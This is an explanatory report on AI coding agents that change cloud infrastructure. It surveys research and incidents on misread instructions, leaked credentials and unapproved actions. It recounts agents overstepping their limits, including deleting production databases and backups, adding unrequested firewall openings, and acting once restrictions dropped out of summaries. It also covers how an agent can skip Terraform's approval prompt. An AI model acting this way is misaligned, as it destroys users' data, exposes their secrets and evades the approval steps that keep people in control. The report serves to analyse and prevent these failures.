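# AI agents in infrastructure changes: misread instructions, exposed credentials and unapproved actions

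## How an AI agent changes infrastructure

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and calls services in a loop to finish a task that someone has stated in ordinary language. Programmers took up such agents to write application code. Many now also hand them changes to infrastructure, meaning the servers, databases, networks and access rights that an application needs in order to run. On the code-sharing site GitHub, agents proposed fewer than 100 such changes a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, by the count of Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*

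These changes can go wrong without any attacker. The agent may misread what the user wanted. It may leave a password or an access key where unauthorized people can find it. Or it may do something nobody asked for, such as deleting a database that was blocking its task.

### Infrastructure as code

An administrator can create a server by clicking through a cloud provider's web pages or by using infrastructure as code. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* introduces the second method for beginners. Files describe which servers, networks, databases and permissions should exist, and a tool builds or alters the real ones to match. The files are declarative, which means their author writes down the end state and the tool works out the steps. Because the files are text, a team can keep every version and review a change before anyone acts on it.

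Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is a widely used tool of this kind. Barrak and colleagues collected 349,975 proposed changes to the files of five such tools, and 291,804 of them involved Terraform.

Edits to a Terraform file take effect in the cloud only after two further steps, plan and apply. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan step reads the existing resources, compares them with the files and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy, without making those changes. The apply step normally asks for approval, then makes the changes by sending requests to the cloud provider.

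The comparison also depends on the state file, Terraform's record of which real resources it manages. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a configuration entry named "foo" that the record links to a real server with the ID i-abcd1234. If someone removes that entry from the configuration, Terraform plans to destroy the server because it is still in the record. If the state file is empty, Terraform has no link between the configuration and a system that is already running, so it wrongly plans to build everything again, even when the configuration is correct. By default, Terraform keeps the state file as text on the machine where it ran. HashiCorp's *State* recommends a shared remote store instead, partly because a team can lose a local file.

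Most organisations keep at least two copies of their system, including production, which customers use, and staging, which is for testing. Terraform can build both from the same files, with a separate state for each, and one setting selects between them. An engineer can choose the setting with an environment variable, a value that stays set in a terminal session until someone clears it. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* advises against this for people working at a terminal, because they can easily forget it is set and apply changes to the wrong state. An agent working in the same terminal inherits the variable.

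### One request, from prompt to live database

Suppose a developer types "add a test database". The agent searches the repository, the project's store of code, for the files that define the existing databases. It copies their pattern into a new entry of perhaps a dozen lines and runs a plan to check the result, which lists one resource to add and none to change or destroy. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the main version of the code.

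The pull request sets off a pipeline, a series of jobs that a service runs automatically whenever the code changes. In the setup from HashiCorp's *Automate Terraform with GitHub Actions*, the first job produces a new plan and posts a comment with the three counts and a link to the details. A colleague reads the edited lines and the plan, then merges the pull request. Merging starts a second job, which applies the configuration and creates the database in a few minutes.

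The plan that the colleague read is a preview. After the merge, the pipeline computes a new plan from the main version of the code and, in the tutorial's setup, applies it without another human review. If somebody has changed the infrastructure in the meantime, the two plans can differ, and HashiCorp warns that Terraform may then make changes nobody had the chance to review. A stricter pipeline saves the plan to a file, has a person approve it, and applies that exact file. HashiCorp strongly recommends manual review for production and advises limiting automatic approval to non-critical infrastructure.

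### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a user's request. A program on the user's computer assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. The model cannot run anything itself, so the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before it ends with a message that contains no tool call.

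For the test database, the first plan might fail because the new entry lacks a network name. The program adds the error message to the prompt, the model proposes opening the network file, the program returns its contents, and the model proposes a corrected entry. This process lets agents recover from errors without help, but it also makes each action depend on the text that earlier actions produced, including error messages that suggest a bad fix.

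A model's context window is the text it has before it at a given moment. The window has a fixed maximum length and holds the user's request, every file the agent has opened and every line of command output. If a command prints a password, the password enters the context, and an agent that works like Codex sends it to the model's provider again with each later request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also writes every message and tool result to an unencrypted log on the user's disk, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*.

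When the context window fills up, the program replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so a user's nine o'clock instruction to "leave production alone" may be gone by noon. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the program loads at the start of every session.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

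An agent on a developer's machine generally has no identity of its own. Claude Code, for example, can run any command that its user could run from the terminal. If the developer is logged in to the cloud account as an administrator, the agent's commands run with administrator rights, and the cloud provider cannot tell them from the developer's own. Some programs run the agent's commands in a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

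An agent that proposes changes through pull requests does not need a cloud credential. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the company's hosted service, HCP Terraform, stores the keys to the cloud account, and GitHub stores only a token for reaching that service. But the pipeline applies whatever someone merges, using its own permissions, which are often broad. Even before a merge, a pipeline that runs a plan for every pull request may give that plan access to secrets, and HashiCorp points out that anyone able to submit a pull request could then discover them.

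### Between a mistake and the live system

How far an error travels depends on which of three arrangements the developer is using.

A copilot in the narrow sense only suggests code. According to GitHub, its version offers the next lines as the programmer types, and the programmer can accept all or part of the suggestion, dismiss it or keep typing. A wrong database entry has to get past the person who accepts it, then the plan and any review the team requires. The obvious weak point is a programmer who accepts suggestions without reading them.

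An agent that opens pull requests does the whole task but leaves someone else to decide whether to accept the change. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a temporary environment behind a firewall. It can push to only one branch, a separate copy of the code, and cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. The person who asked for the change cannot approve it either, and by default the pipeline does not run until someone with write access clicks a button. Administrators can let the pipeline start without that click. GitHub has since added an option, off by default, that lets them count its automated reviewer's approval towards the number of approvals a repository requires.

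When an agent acts directly on a live cloud account, its changes do not go through a later review. The remaining safeguards are the agent program's permission settings, the limits on the credentials it uses, and Terraform's request for approval. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, the auto-approve option skips this request, for deletions as well as additions. Terraform also skips it when the command includes a saved plan file, because it treats supplying the file as approval. The agent writes the command, so it can add the auto-approve option. It can also bypass Terraform and delete a database through the cloud provider's command-line tool, in which case there is no plan to read.

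Control over an agent's actions therefore depends largely on the agent program's own settings, which differ between products. GitHub's *Application card* describes a command-line agent that requires explicit permission before it modifies a file or runs a command. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier, a second automated check, reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, instead of asking the user. Users can switch to a manual mode that asks them for approval.

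Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, sort these arrangements into six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete to agents that start tasks on their own. They stress that a level describes how someone uses an agent, not the product itself, since the same agent may wait for approval of every edit in one team and work unattended in another. Their second-highest level, the "autonomous agent", covers any use in which a person checks only the finished outcome, whether a pull request or a deployed application. That grouping is too coarse for infrastructure, because a deployment has already taken effect by the time someone checks it, while a pull request has not yet changed anything.

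### Why an infrastructure mistake is different

A bug in application code usually has to pass through tests and a release before it causes harm, and restoring the old version often fixes the problem. An infrastructure change takes effect when Terraform applies it. Barrak and colleagues observe that such a change can open a network path, grant a permission or start costly resources. They estimate that about one in ten human-written infrastructure pull requests broadened someone's access.

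Restoring the old file does not undo all the effects of a change. If an apply deletes a database and the developer puts the missing lines back, Terraform will build a new, empty database with the same name. The data can be recovered only if a backup exists and the same change did not delete it too. A developer can close a wrongly opened network port in a minute, but cannot take back data that strangers copied while it was open. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic states that this does not extend to databases or deployments.

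A small edit can also have a large effect. Terraform cannot change some properties of a resource in place, so a one-word change in a file can make it destroy the resource and create a replacement. A configuration that deploys successfully may still be insecure. Jha and colleagues cite research on AI-generated infrastructure code in which more than 90% of the configurations would deploy but fewer than 10% passed the security checks. In most such cases, an agent that stops when the command succeeds will leave security problems unfixed.

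### The three failures

A *misread instruction* is one where the agent does something other than what the user meant, either because the request was ambiguous or because the agent lost track of part of it.

*Plain text exposure* means that a credential (a password, key or token that grants access to a system) is unencrypted in a place where people or programs that don't need it can read it. It counts as exposure even if nobody has read it yet.

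An *unapproved action* is one outside what the user asked for or permitted, whether or not the system allowed it. An administrator's credentials allow almost everything, so a command's success is not evidence that anyone wanted it. An agent that misreads a request will often take an unapproved action, but it can also overstep while carrying out a request it understood.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells an agent to "add a test database for the new checkout page" and goes to lunch. The terminal is still set to production from earlier work. The agent interprets "test" as the database's purpose rather than the environment it belongs in, and creates it in production. The checkout page runs in staging and cannot reach the database, so the agent, without being asked, adds a firewall rule that allows connections from any address on the internet. It then writes the database password into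 a settings file, saves the file to the shared repository, sees the connection succeed and reports that the test database is ready.

Each of these errors does fairly little harm on its own. An empty database in the wrong place costs a little money, an open port still requires a password, and a leaked password is of limited use behind a closed firewall. Together they let anyone who can read the repository log in to a database inside the production network. Every command in the sequence ran with the developer's valid credentials.

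## Writing the instruction, and how agents misread it

The instruction "Add a test database for the new checkout page" doesn't specify the environment, the cloud account, or whether the agent may change the firewall. A colleague would know most of this or ask. An agent has only the text in its context window, and if it doesn't ask, it fills the gaps with whatever fits the files and command output already there.

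*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the results of this guessing. The researchers built 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and based each on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Within a task, the environment and the correct action stayed the same while the wording varied, which produced 2,208 prompts in total. Some versions stated the action less clearly, some identified the object less precisely, and some moved the work from a contained system to a shared one. Five combinations of agent program and model ran the prompts with no approval step, and a script compared each system before and after.

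### The wrong target

When the prompt named the object in full, the agent did what was asked and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the prompt used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects, that figure fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed the wrong object in 75.1% of the runs. Vagueness about the action lowered the figure less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, because an agent can often work out what to do once it knows which object the user means. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would reach a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

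This error is easy to make with staging and production, because teams often build both from the same files and give their parts the same names. A developer might ask an agent to restart "the api service" when both environments have one and the terminal is connected to production. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, an agent working on a staging task deleted the company's production database.

Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models may well guess the intended target better, but they still can't read it from an instruction that doesn't name it.

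### Missing facts and broad verbs

Users also leave out facts they take for granted. Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete any storage folder that nothing uses. The agent searches the code, finds no mention of one folder and deletes it. The developer knew that the company's accountants download reports from that folder every quarter, but didn't think to mention it. Sometimes the fact is in the repository and the agent does not look. The first finding of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their tasks, is that agents act before reading the code they depend on, or misread it.

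Verbs such as "clean up", "fix" and "tidy" set no limit on the work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a casual request to clean up a directory of five files. A cautious agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest. An overeager one also deletes .env.old, which fits the wording of the request but destroys the only copy of the production credentials. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. It used scenarios designed to bring out this behaviour, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary work.

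### Restrictions that drop out of a long session

The summaries that replace a long conversation exist to keep the work going, and they preserve the goal better than the limits on it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, with the restriction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarised. A scripted message then told it to carry on, without authorising any deletion, and in 30 sessions it deleted emails. The summary had omitted the restriction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the restriction in the first message after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which is well behind the current best models.

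How often summaries drop a restriction depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues planted restrictions in long filler transcripts, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries kept about 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated in 44 real coding sessions. The second figure is probably closer to everyday use. But those summaries lost instructions about how to work and what not to do, which would include "Leave production alone", about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

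*The Missing Boundary* (2026) includes a scenario in which an agent has to restore a production service but must wait for the release owner's approval before it rolls anything back. Across the tests, agents never overstepped when the summary kept such rules, but they overstepped in 87% of runs when it left them out.

### Other text that competes with the request

Many projects keep their standing instructions for agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. This file can contradict the user's request. If it still lists db-2 as the staging database months after the team moved customers onto db-2, an agent that follows the file will destroy live data when told to "reset the staging database", even though the request was clear. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises results from Xu and Wu, who found that Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices.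 Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Files, tickets and command output can also contain text that looks like an instruction. The model receives this text in the same context window as the user's request and may act on it. For example, an agent that opens a ticket for background may read a colleague's note, "drop the old customer table after the migration", and drop the table immediately, even if the colleague meant it as a plan for next month.

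Error messages have the same effect. Database tools often refuse a destructive command with an error message that includes the option for overriding the refusal. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), Will Madden, who leads engineering on the database tool Prisma, describes an agent that followed such a message after a request about a single field. The project's settings file pointed at production, and the database lost 87 tables.

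### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026 a Reddit user wrote that Claude Code had wiped a project's entire database within ten minutes of first use. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reproduces the start of the post and dates the event to July 28. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The title, which means "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," is a translation of the agent's own message.

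The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website. They connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it read the repository, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. The project used Prisma, which changes that structure through command files called migrations.

To compare the migrations with a database, older versions of Prisma replay the whole migration history in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma usually creates it automatically, but hosting companies often don't allow that, so the user supplies an address by hand. Madden explains that Prisma empties the database at that address at the start of every run, without a confirmation prompt.

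The agent ran a comparison and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including nearly 130 entries about software tools, the user accounts and the reviews. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared altogether, because the old migrations had never defined them. The agent then stopped to check for damage and reported what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies.

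The command only compares two structures, and nothing in its name suggests deletion. The danger came from one option, whose value has to be a database that can safely be erased. No account of the case mentions an instruction that marked the database as live or ruled out a reset, but a careful reader of Prisma's documentation would have found a warning against using the same address for this database and the main one. People miss the warning too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a user called azarapersi reports running the same command against a production database and losing every table, and doesn't mention an agent. Madden blames such losses on the tool, not the agent. He is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but azarapersi's case supports his view.

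### How DataTalks.Club lost its production database

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, published his account of the loss within days, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026).

The course platform ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud, and Terraform managed it. On the evening of February 26, 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised a separate Terraform setup for the new site. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so one configuration covered both systems. He had also just changed laptops and assumed Terraform's state file was in shared online storage, but it was on the old machine.

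| Step | What the state file recorded | What the agent concluded and did | Chance of a correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan on the new laptop | Nothing, so Terraform planned to build everything, about 100 resources | Accepted the plan and began to apply it | Good. Grigorev expected five or six new resources, and the AWS account would have shown the platform running |
| Cleanup | The duplicates that Terraform had built before Grigorev stopped it | Looked for the duplicates in the AWS account and deleted them there, without Terraform | The reading was correct. A Terraform deletion now would have removed only duplicates |
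| Arrival of the old files | The real course platform | Unpacked Grigorev's archive from the old laptop and replaced the new state file with the old one | Still good. A list of the file's contents would have included the production database |
| Deletion | The real course platform | Concluded that Terraform had created the duplicates and should remove them, then ran `terraform destroy` | The last chance. A preview would have listed the production database |

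The agent's argument for the final command was sound for the earlier state file, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could have removed them cleanly. After the state file was swapped, the same command applied to the platform. Grigorev had not noticed the agent unpacking the archive, so he found the argument logical and let the command run. The agent was better placed to spot the problem because it had unpacked the archive itself.

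The command deleted the database, the network and the servers. It also deleted the automatic backups, which AWS removes along with their database. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill, and AWS found a copy that customers cannot see. It restored the data 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in the table of answers.

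Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the database would have survived them if the old state file had not arrived during the cleanup. Grigorev does not blame the agent. He has since moved the state file to shared storage, set up backups that Terraform does not manage, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

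In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled explicitly telling the agent before the cleanup not to touch production, to delete only the new resources and to show him the list first. These instructions are not in the first account.

### Do agents ask?

A clarifying question at the right moment would have prevented either loss. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents asked for clarification in between 1.7% of runs (DeepSeek-v4) and 44.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code). The rate also depended on the agent program. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own Codex, but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, another agent program. The researchers suspect that this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more harm.

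*ClarEval* (2026) tested eleven agents on short programming exercises altered to omit a goal or premise, or to make a term ambiguous. Most of the agents had no systematic way of clarifying a request, and they had particular trouble with ambiguous terms.

Agents with incomplete instructions do better when they ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 100 real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave agents an incomplete description of the software the client wanted. Another model, which knew the full requirements, played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of the jobs when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The corresponding figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. The agents were told to ask, so these results show how much questions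 help, not how readily agents ask them. The jobs also involved new software, where mistakes do less harm than on a live network.

The gap between 49% and 75% suggests that the agents did not learn everything they needed from their questions. Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the agent described it wrongly afterwards in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model.

### Do instruction files work?

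Users can write rules once in an instruction file instead of repeating them, but agents may not obey them. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of such files from real projects and 6,541 changes that agents made while those versions were in force. They used a language model to write small scripts that test whether a change obeys a given instruction, and managed to check 2,053 instructions.

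On average, agents obeyed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% of them never. These figures are rough, since half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and when one of the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts, only 71.3% tested what they were supposed to test. A bigger limitation for infrastructure is that the method checks only the finished files, which don't show whether an agent followed a rule such as "show me the plan before you apply it".

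In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how wording affects compliance. They added one harmless rule to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to put a marker comment in every function it added or changed. They phrased the rule as a direct order, as an order with a reason, as a condition ("If you add or modify...") and as a prohibition ("Never add or modify... without..."). The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent complied throughout.

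| Agent program and model | Direct order | Order with reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Instructions worded as conditions did worse than either kind of order in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. The researchers attribute this to the agent first having to judge whether the condition applies to what it is doing. The poor result for prohibitions is harder to interpret because each style was tested with only one sentence, and "never modify a function without the comment" is a clumsy double negative. A simpler prohibition, such as "Do not delete anything", might do much better.

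The choice of model and agent program mattered more than the phrasing. The arrangement of the file seems to matter least. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that McMillan varied it across 1,650 Claude Code sessions and saw no measurable change in how often the agent obeyed.

### A safer instruction

The request for a test database could look like this:

> Work only in the staging environment, in the AWS account shop-staging. Add one database called checkout-test. Leave every existing resource as it is, including firewall rules and the state file. Before you change anything, confirm which account and environment this terminal is using, run a plan and show it to me. I expect one resource to add, none to change and none to destroy. Wait for my reply before you apply it. If the plan shows anything else, or a command fails, stop and ask me.

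The first sentence, which names the exact resource, matters most. Ji and colleagues call this the easiest way for a user to influence what an agent does, and their figures support that. The instruction to leave existing resources alone covers those the user didn't think of, such as a firewall rule when the request is for a database.

If the instruction states the expected result of the plan, the agent can check the plan against it. Grigorev knew that his change needed five or six resources, but the agent didn't have that number, so it had no reason to stop when the plan listed a hundred.

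The order to wait for a reply is deliberately unconditional. Agents followed conditional instructions less reliably in the marker-comment experiment, so "If the plan shows anything else, stop" should not be the only barrier before the apply step. Production calls for even more caution, so the user may prefer to ask the agent only for the plan and run the rest by hand.

In a long session, the user should repeat the restrictions after each summary and again before any destructive action. Rules that always hold belong in the instruction file, but only if someone keeps it up to date, because a file that names the wrong staging database is worse than no file.

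### Why wording cannot guarantee compliance

An instruction is part of the text from which the model generates its next command, and it only makes some commands more likely than others. Unless the agent program or the cloud account has a separate check, nothing compares the command with the instruction before it runs. Even Claude Opus 5, given the best of the four wordings of a rule that only asked for a comment, failed to comply fully in 22% of sessions.

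Agents can be far less likely to follow a rule when it prevents them from finishing the task. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an evaluation of four models on open-source projects whose rules required agents to refuse to contribute. None of the models complied, and putting the exact rule into the prompt did not help.

Automatic checks outside the model work better than rules in the prompt alone. The tool ContextCov turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into such checks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports 88.3% compliance with ContextCov, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

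A more obedient agent would not have prevented the damage at DataTalks.Club either. If Grigorev remembers his instruction correctly, he plainly told the agent not to touch production, and it ran a command that it thought would delete only duplicates.

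## How credentials end up in plain text

The checkout page needs a password to use its new test database. Suppose the password is tulip-4471 and the developer saves it in a file called .env, where many projects keep local settings. Git, which records each version of the code, is set to ignore that file, so the only copy is on one laptop. The password is already in plain text, but few people can reach it. Once an agent starts working in the same folder, the password can spread to a dozen other places, and deleting the line from .env removes none of those copies.

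### Settings files and environment variables

An agent that needs to know which port the database uses will often open the whole .env file. The password is in the same file, so it enters the context window too. The agent can also pick up the password without opening the file, because many programs copy the file's contents into environment variables when they start, and a single command prints every variable in the session.

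Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reported a leak on November 22. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked live credentials, including production passwords and HR tokens. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The story appears to come from the security company NordLayer, because the article carries the tag of its monitoring product, AI Scout. If so, the story relies on the word of a vendor that sells protection against such leaks. The assistant's confession is weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible admission even when the details are wrong.

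Agents also come across credentials unrelated to their task. In the PocketOS incident, the agent took an access token from an unrelated file, according to GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials. Developers sometimes give agents credentials directly. Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, gives the example of someone who pastes a failing request, including its key, into the chat to ask why it fails.

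### Transcripts, memory files and the model's provider

Once tulip-4471 is in the context window, it is sent to the model's provider. Claude Code also saves it in the session log on the laptop. NordLayer sells employers a desktop sensor that reads coding agents' session files, and a malicious program running under the same user account could read them too.

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, and a password can end up in those notes. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* describes a filter in its NemoClaw software that checks what an agent is about to write to these memory files and blocks anything that matches one of 14 patterns. Filters like this work well for keys with a fixed format, such as AWS access keys, which begin with the same few letters. A password like tulip-4471 has no fixed format, so it would probably get through.

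Data can also leave the laptop without entering the model's context. Sonar reports that a security researcher captured traffic from xAI's Grok Build agent and found it uploading entire repositories to cloud storage. The upload included an unredacted database password the researcher had planted in a .env file.

Few users can see what happens to their prompts after that. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and a decoy credential that raises an alarm when used. The newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened the addresses and tried the AWS credentials. Dragos attributes this partly to break-ins at providers and partly to companies that run models for online marketplaces and read customers' prompts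 without permission. A team that buys access directly from a large model developer avoids the marketplace risk, but not the risk of a break-in.

### Command output and pipeline logs

When a program fails to connect to a database, its error message sometimes includes the full connection address, including the password. An agent investigating the failure may also add a line of code that prints the connection settings. *6 Ways AI Agents Leak Your Secrets* describes how Claude Code, asked why a payment system was failing, printed the complete web request, including a live key for the payment company Stripe. The writer is the only witness and later built a tool that guards against such leaks, but printing a request is an ordinary way to debug it.

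When an agent prints a password on a laptop, it stays in the terminal window and the transcript. In a pipeline, the password goes into a log that the whole team can usually open, and if the GitHub repository is public, anyone with an account may be able to read it. GitHub replaces registered secrets with asterisks, but it looks for the exact text, so it can miss a password that the program has encoded or split up. It also doesn't hide a password that the agent copied from a file without registering it as a secret.

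Debugging code can remain in a program after the bug is fixed. GitGuardian warns that generated code may print or cache a password even when it fetched the password safely, for instance from a vault.

### Code, commits and pull requests

The shortest code that connects to a database has the password written into it. GitGuardian observes that agents may hardcode a key because it is easy and because nearby examples already do so. An agent asked for a quick connection test could easily write a password such as tulip-4471 into the test file, see the test pass and commit the file.

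Git keeps earlier versions of the files people commit. If a developer commits a password and deletes the line the next day, the earlier version still contains it. So does any fork (a separate copy of the repository that someone else controls) made after the commit. The only reliable remedy is to change the password at the database, so that the exposed one no longer works.

An agent may also leak a credential in a pull request by pasting command output into the description or attaching a screenshot to show that the change works. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had posted publicly on GitHub. Many came from agents that had been told to attach screenshots and submit the work for review. Glow found secrets and live administrator access among the images, though most may not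 have contained credentials. Scanners that search only text will miss credentials in images.

### Approved commands that keep their passwords

Suppose the agent proposes a command to list the database's tables, and the command begins with `PGPASSWORD=tulip-4471`. Claude Code asks for permission, and the developer selects "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule allowing the command in a project file named `.claude/settings.local.json`. The rule is sometimes a general pattern, but it can also be the exact command, including the password.

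The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for this file in November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret. These copies contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 AWS keys. One secret was the owner password for a database of medical records. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

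When Claude Code first creates the file in a repository, it keeps the file private by adding it to the list of files that git ignores on the computer in use. This has no effect if someone has already committed the file, and the setting is not copied to other machines with the project. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit that named Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro concludes that Claude often commits the file itself. This is likely, but a co-author line does not show whether the person or the agent chose to include the file.

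Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it had a known key format, or if a password or token stood next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, and only one company confirmed that its key was live. But the method leaves out passwords for databases on private networks, and the search could not cover private repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets, but that is the number of files. The article also reports that Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in older versions, in shared settings files and in chat transcripts that people had saved in their repositories.

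Other reports strongly support the basic finding. A security specialist writing for ironPeak describes committing the same file with database passwords in it and noticing only afterwards. Lakera, another security company, looked for the file in npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included it, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained live credentials. Lakera says established scanners often miss these credentials because the scanners were designed to check source code, not to find keys inside saved commands.

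### Connection settings and instruction files

Agents connect to databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools. A configuration file lists each connection and often has to supply a credential for it. The obvious way to do this is to write the password, such as tulip-4471, directly in the file. If the team then shares the file through its repository, everyone with access to the repository can read the password. GitGuardian recommends that the file contain only a reference to the credential and that another program supply the credential when the connection starts.

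Some developers put credentials into AGENTS.md or a similar instruction file so the agent always has them. Radware's *The New .env* found production database addresses with their passwords in such files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. That suggests developers who wouldn't put a password in a README will still put one in a file for the agent.

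In September 2026, *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues) examined agent configuration in 3,171 public repositories. Of these, 2,660 were working setups and 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts for agents. A scanner applied fixed rules to the files, and a second program repeated its checks. A language model judged the disputed cases, and one researcher reviewed the findings by hand. The researcher agreed with 93.3% of the recorded verdicts overall, but only 70.7% of those the model had decided.

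The study does not count passwords in plain text. Its main result is that 15.4% of the setups had at least one of two weaknesses that can put credentials within reach of the wrong program:

- In 9.8% of setups, an MCP connection ran a software package without specifying its version. Among setups that used MCP at all, the share was 24.5%. If the connection gives the package a database password, a faulty or malicious new release will receive it too.
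- In 6.2%, the settings or a skill approved a broad class of commands in advance, such as any Python program. A Python program can read .env and print it, and the user may never see a request for permission.

One experimental rule did track credentials, looking for a path from a component that read one to a component that used the network. It flagged six repositories, all false alarms. In five, the code used a key with the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the rule misclassified code that counts tokens (the units of text a model processes) as code that reads an access token.

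Kapner and colleagues found their repositories through topic labels, curated lists and marketplaces, so projects that advertise their agent setups are overrepresented. They also did not run anything, and a weak setting in a file may have no effect if the user's settings override it.

### Terraform's state file

Terraform also needs the password to create a database that uses it. If the developer marks the variable that holds the password as sensitive, Terraform prints "(sensitive value)" in the plan instead of tulip-4471. This keeps the password out of the terminal, the pipeline's log and any pull request comment that quotes the plan.

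Marking a password as sensitive changes only what Terraform displays. Terraform still stores the password in the state file as plain text, along with the database's other settings, because on its next run it has to compare the password in the configuration with the one it last applied. A local state file also has a backup beside it, which may hold the same password.

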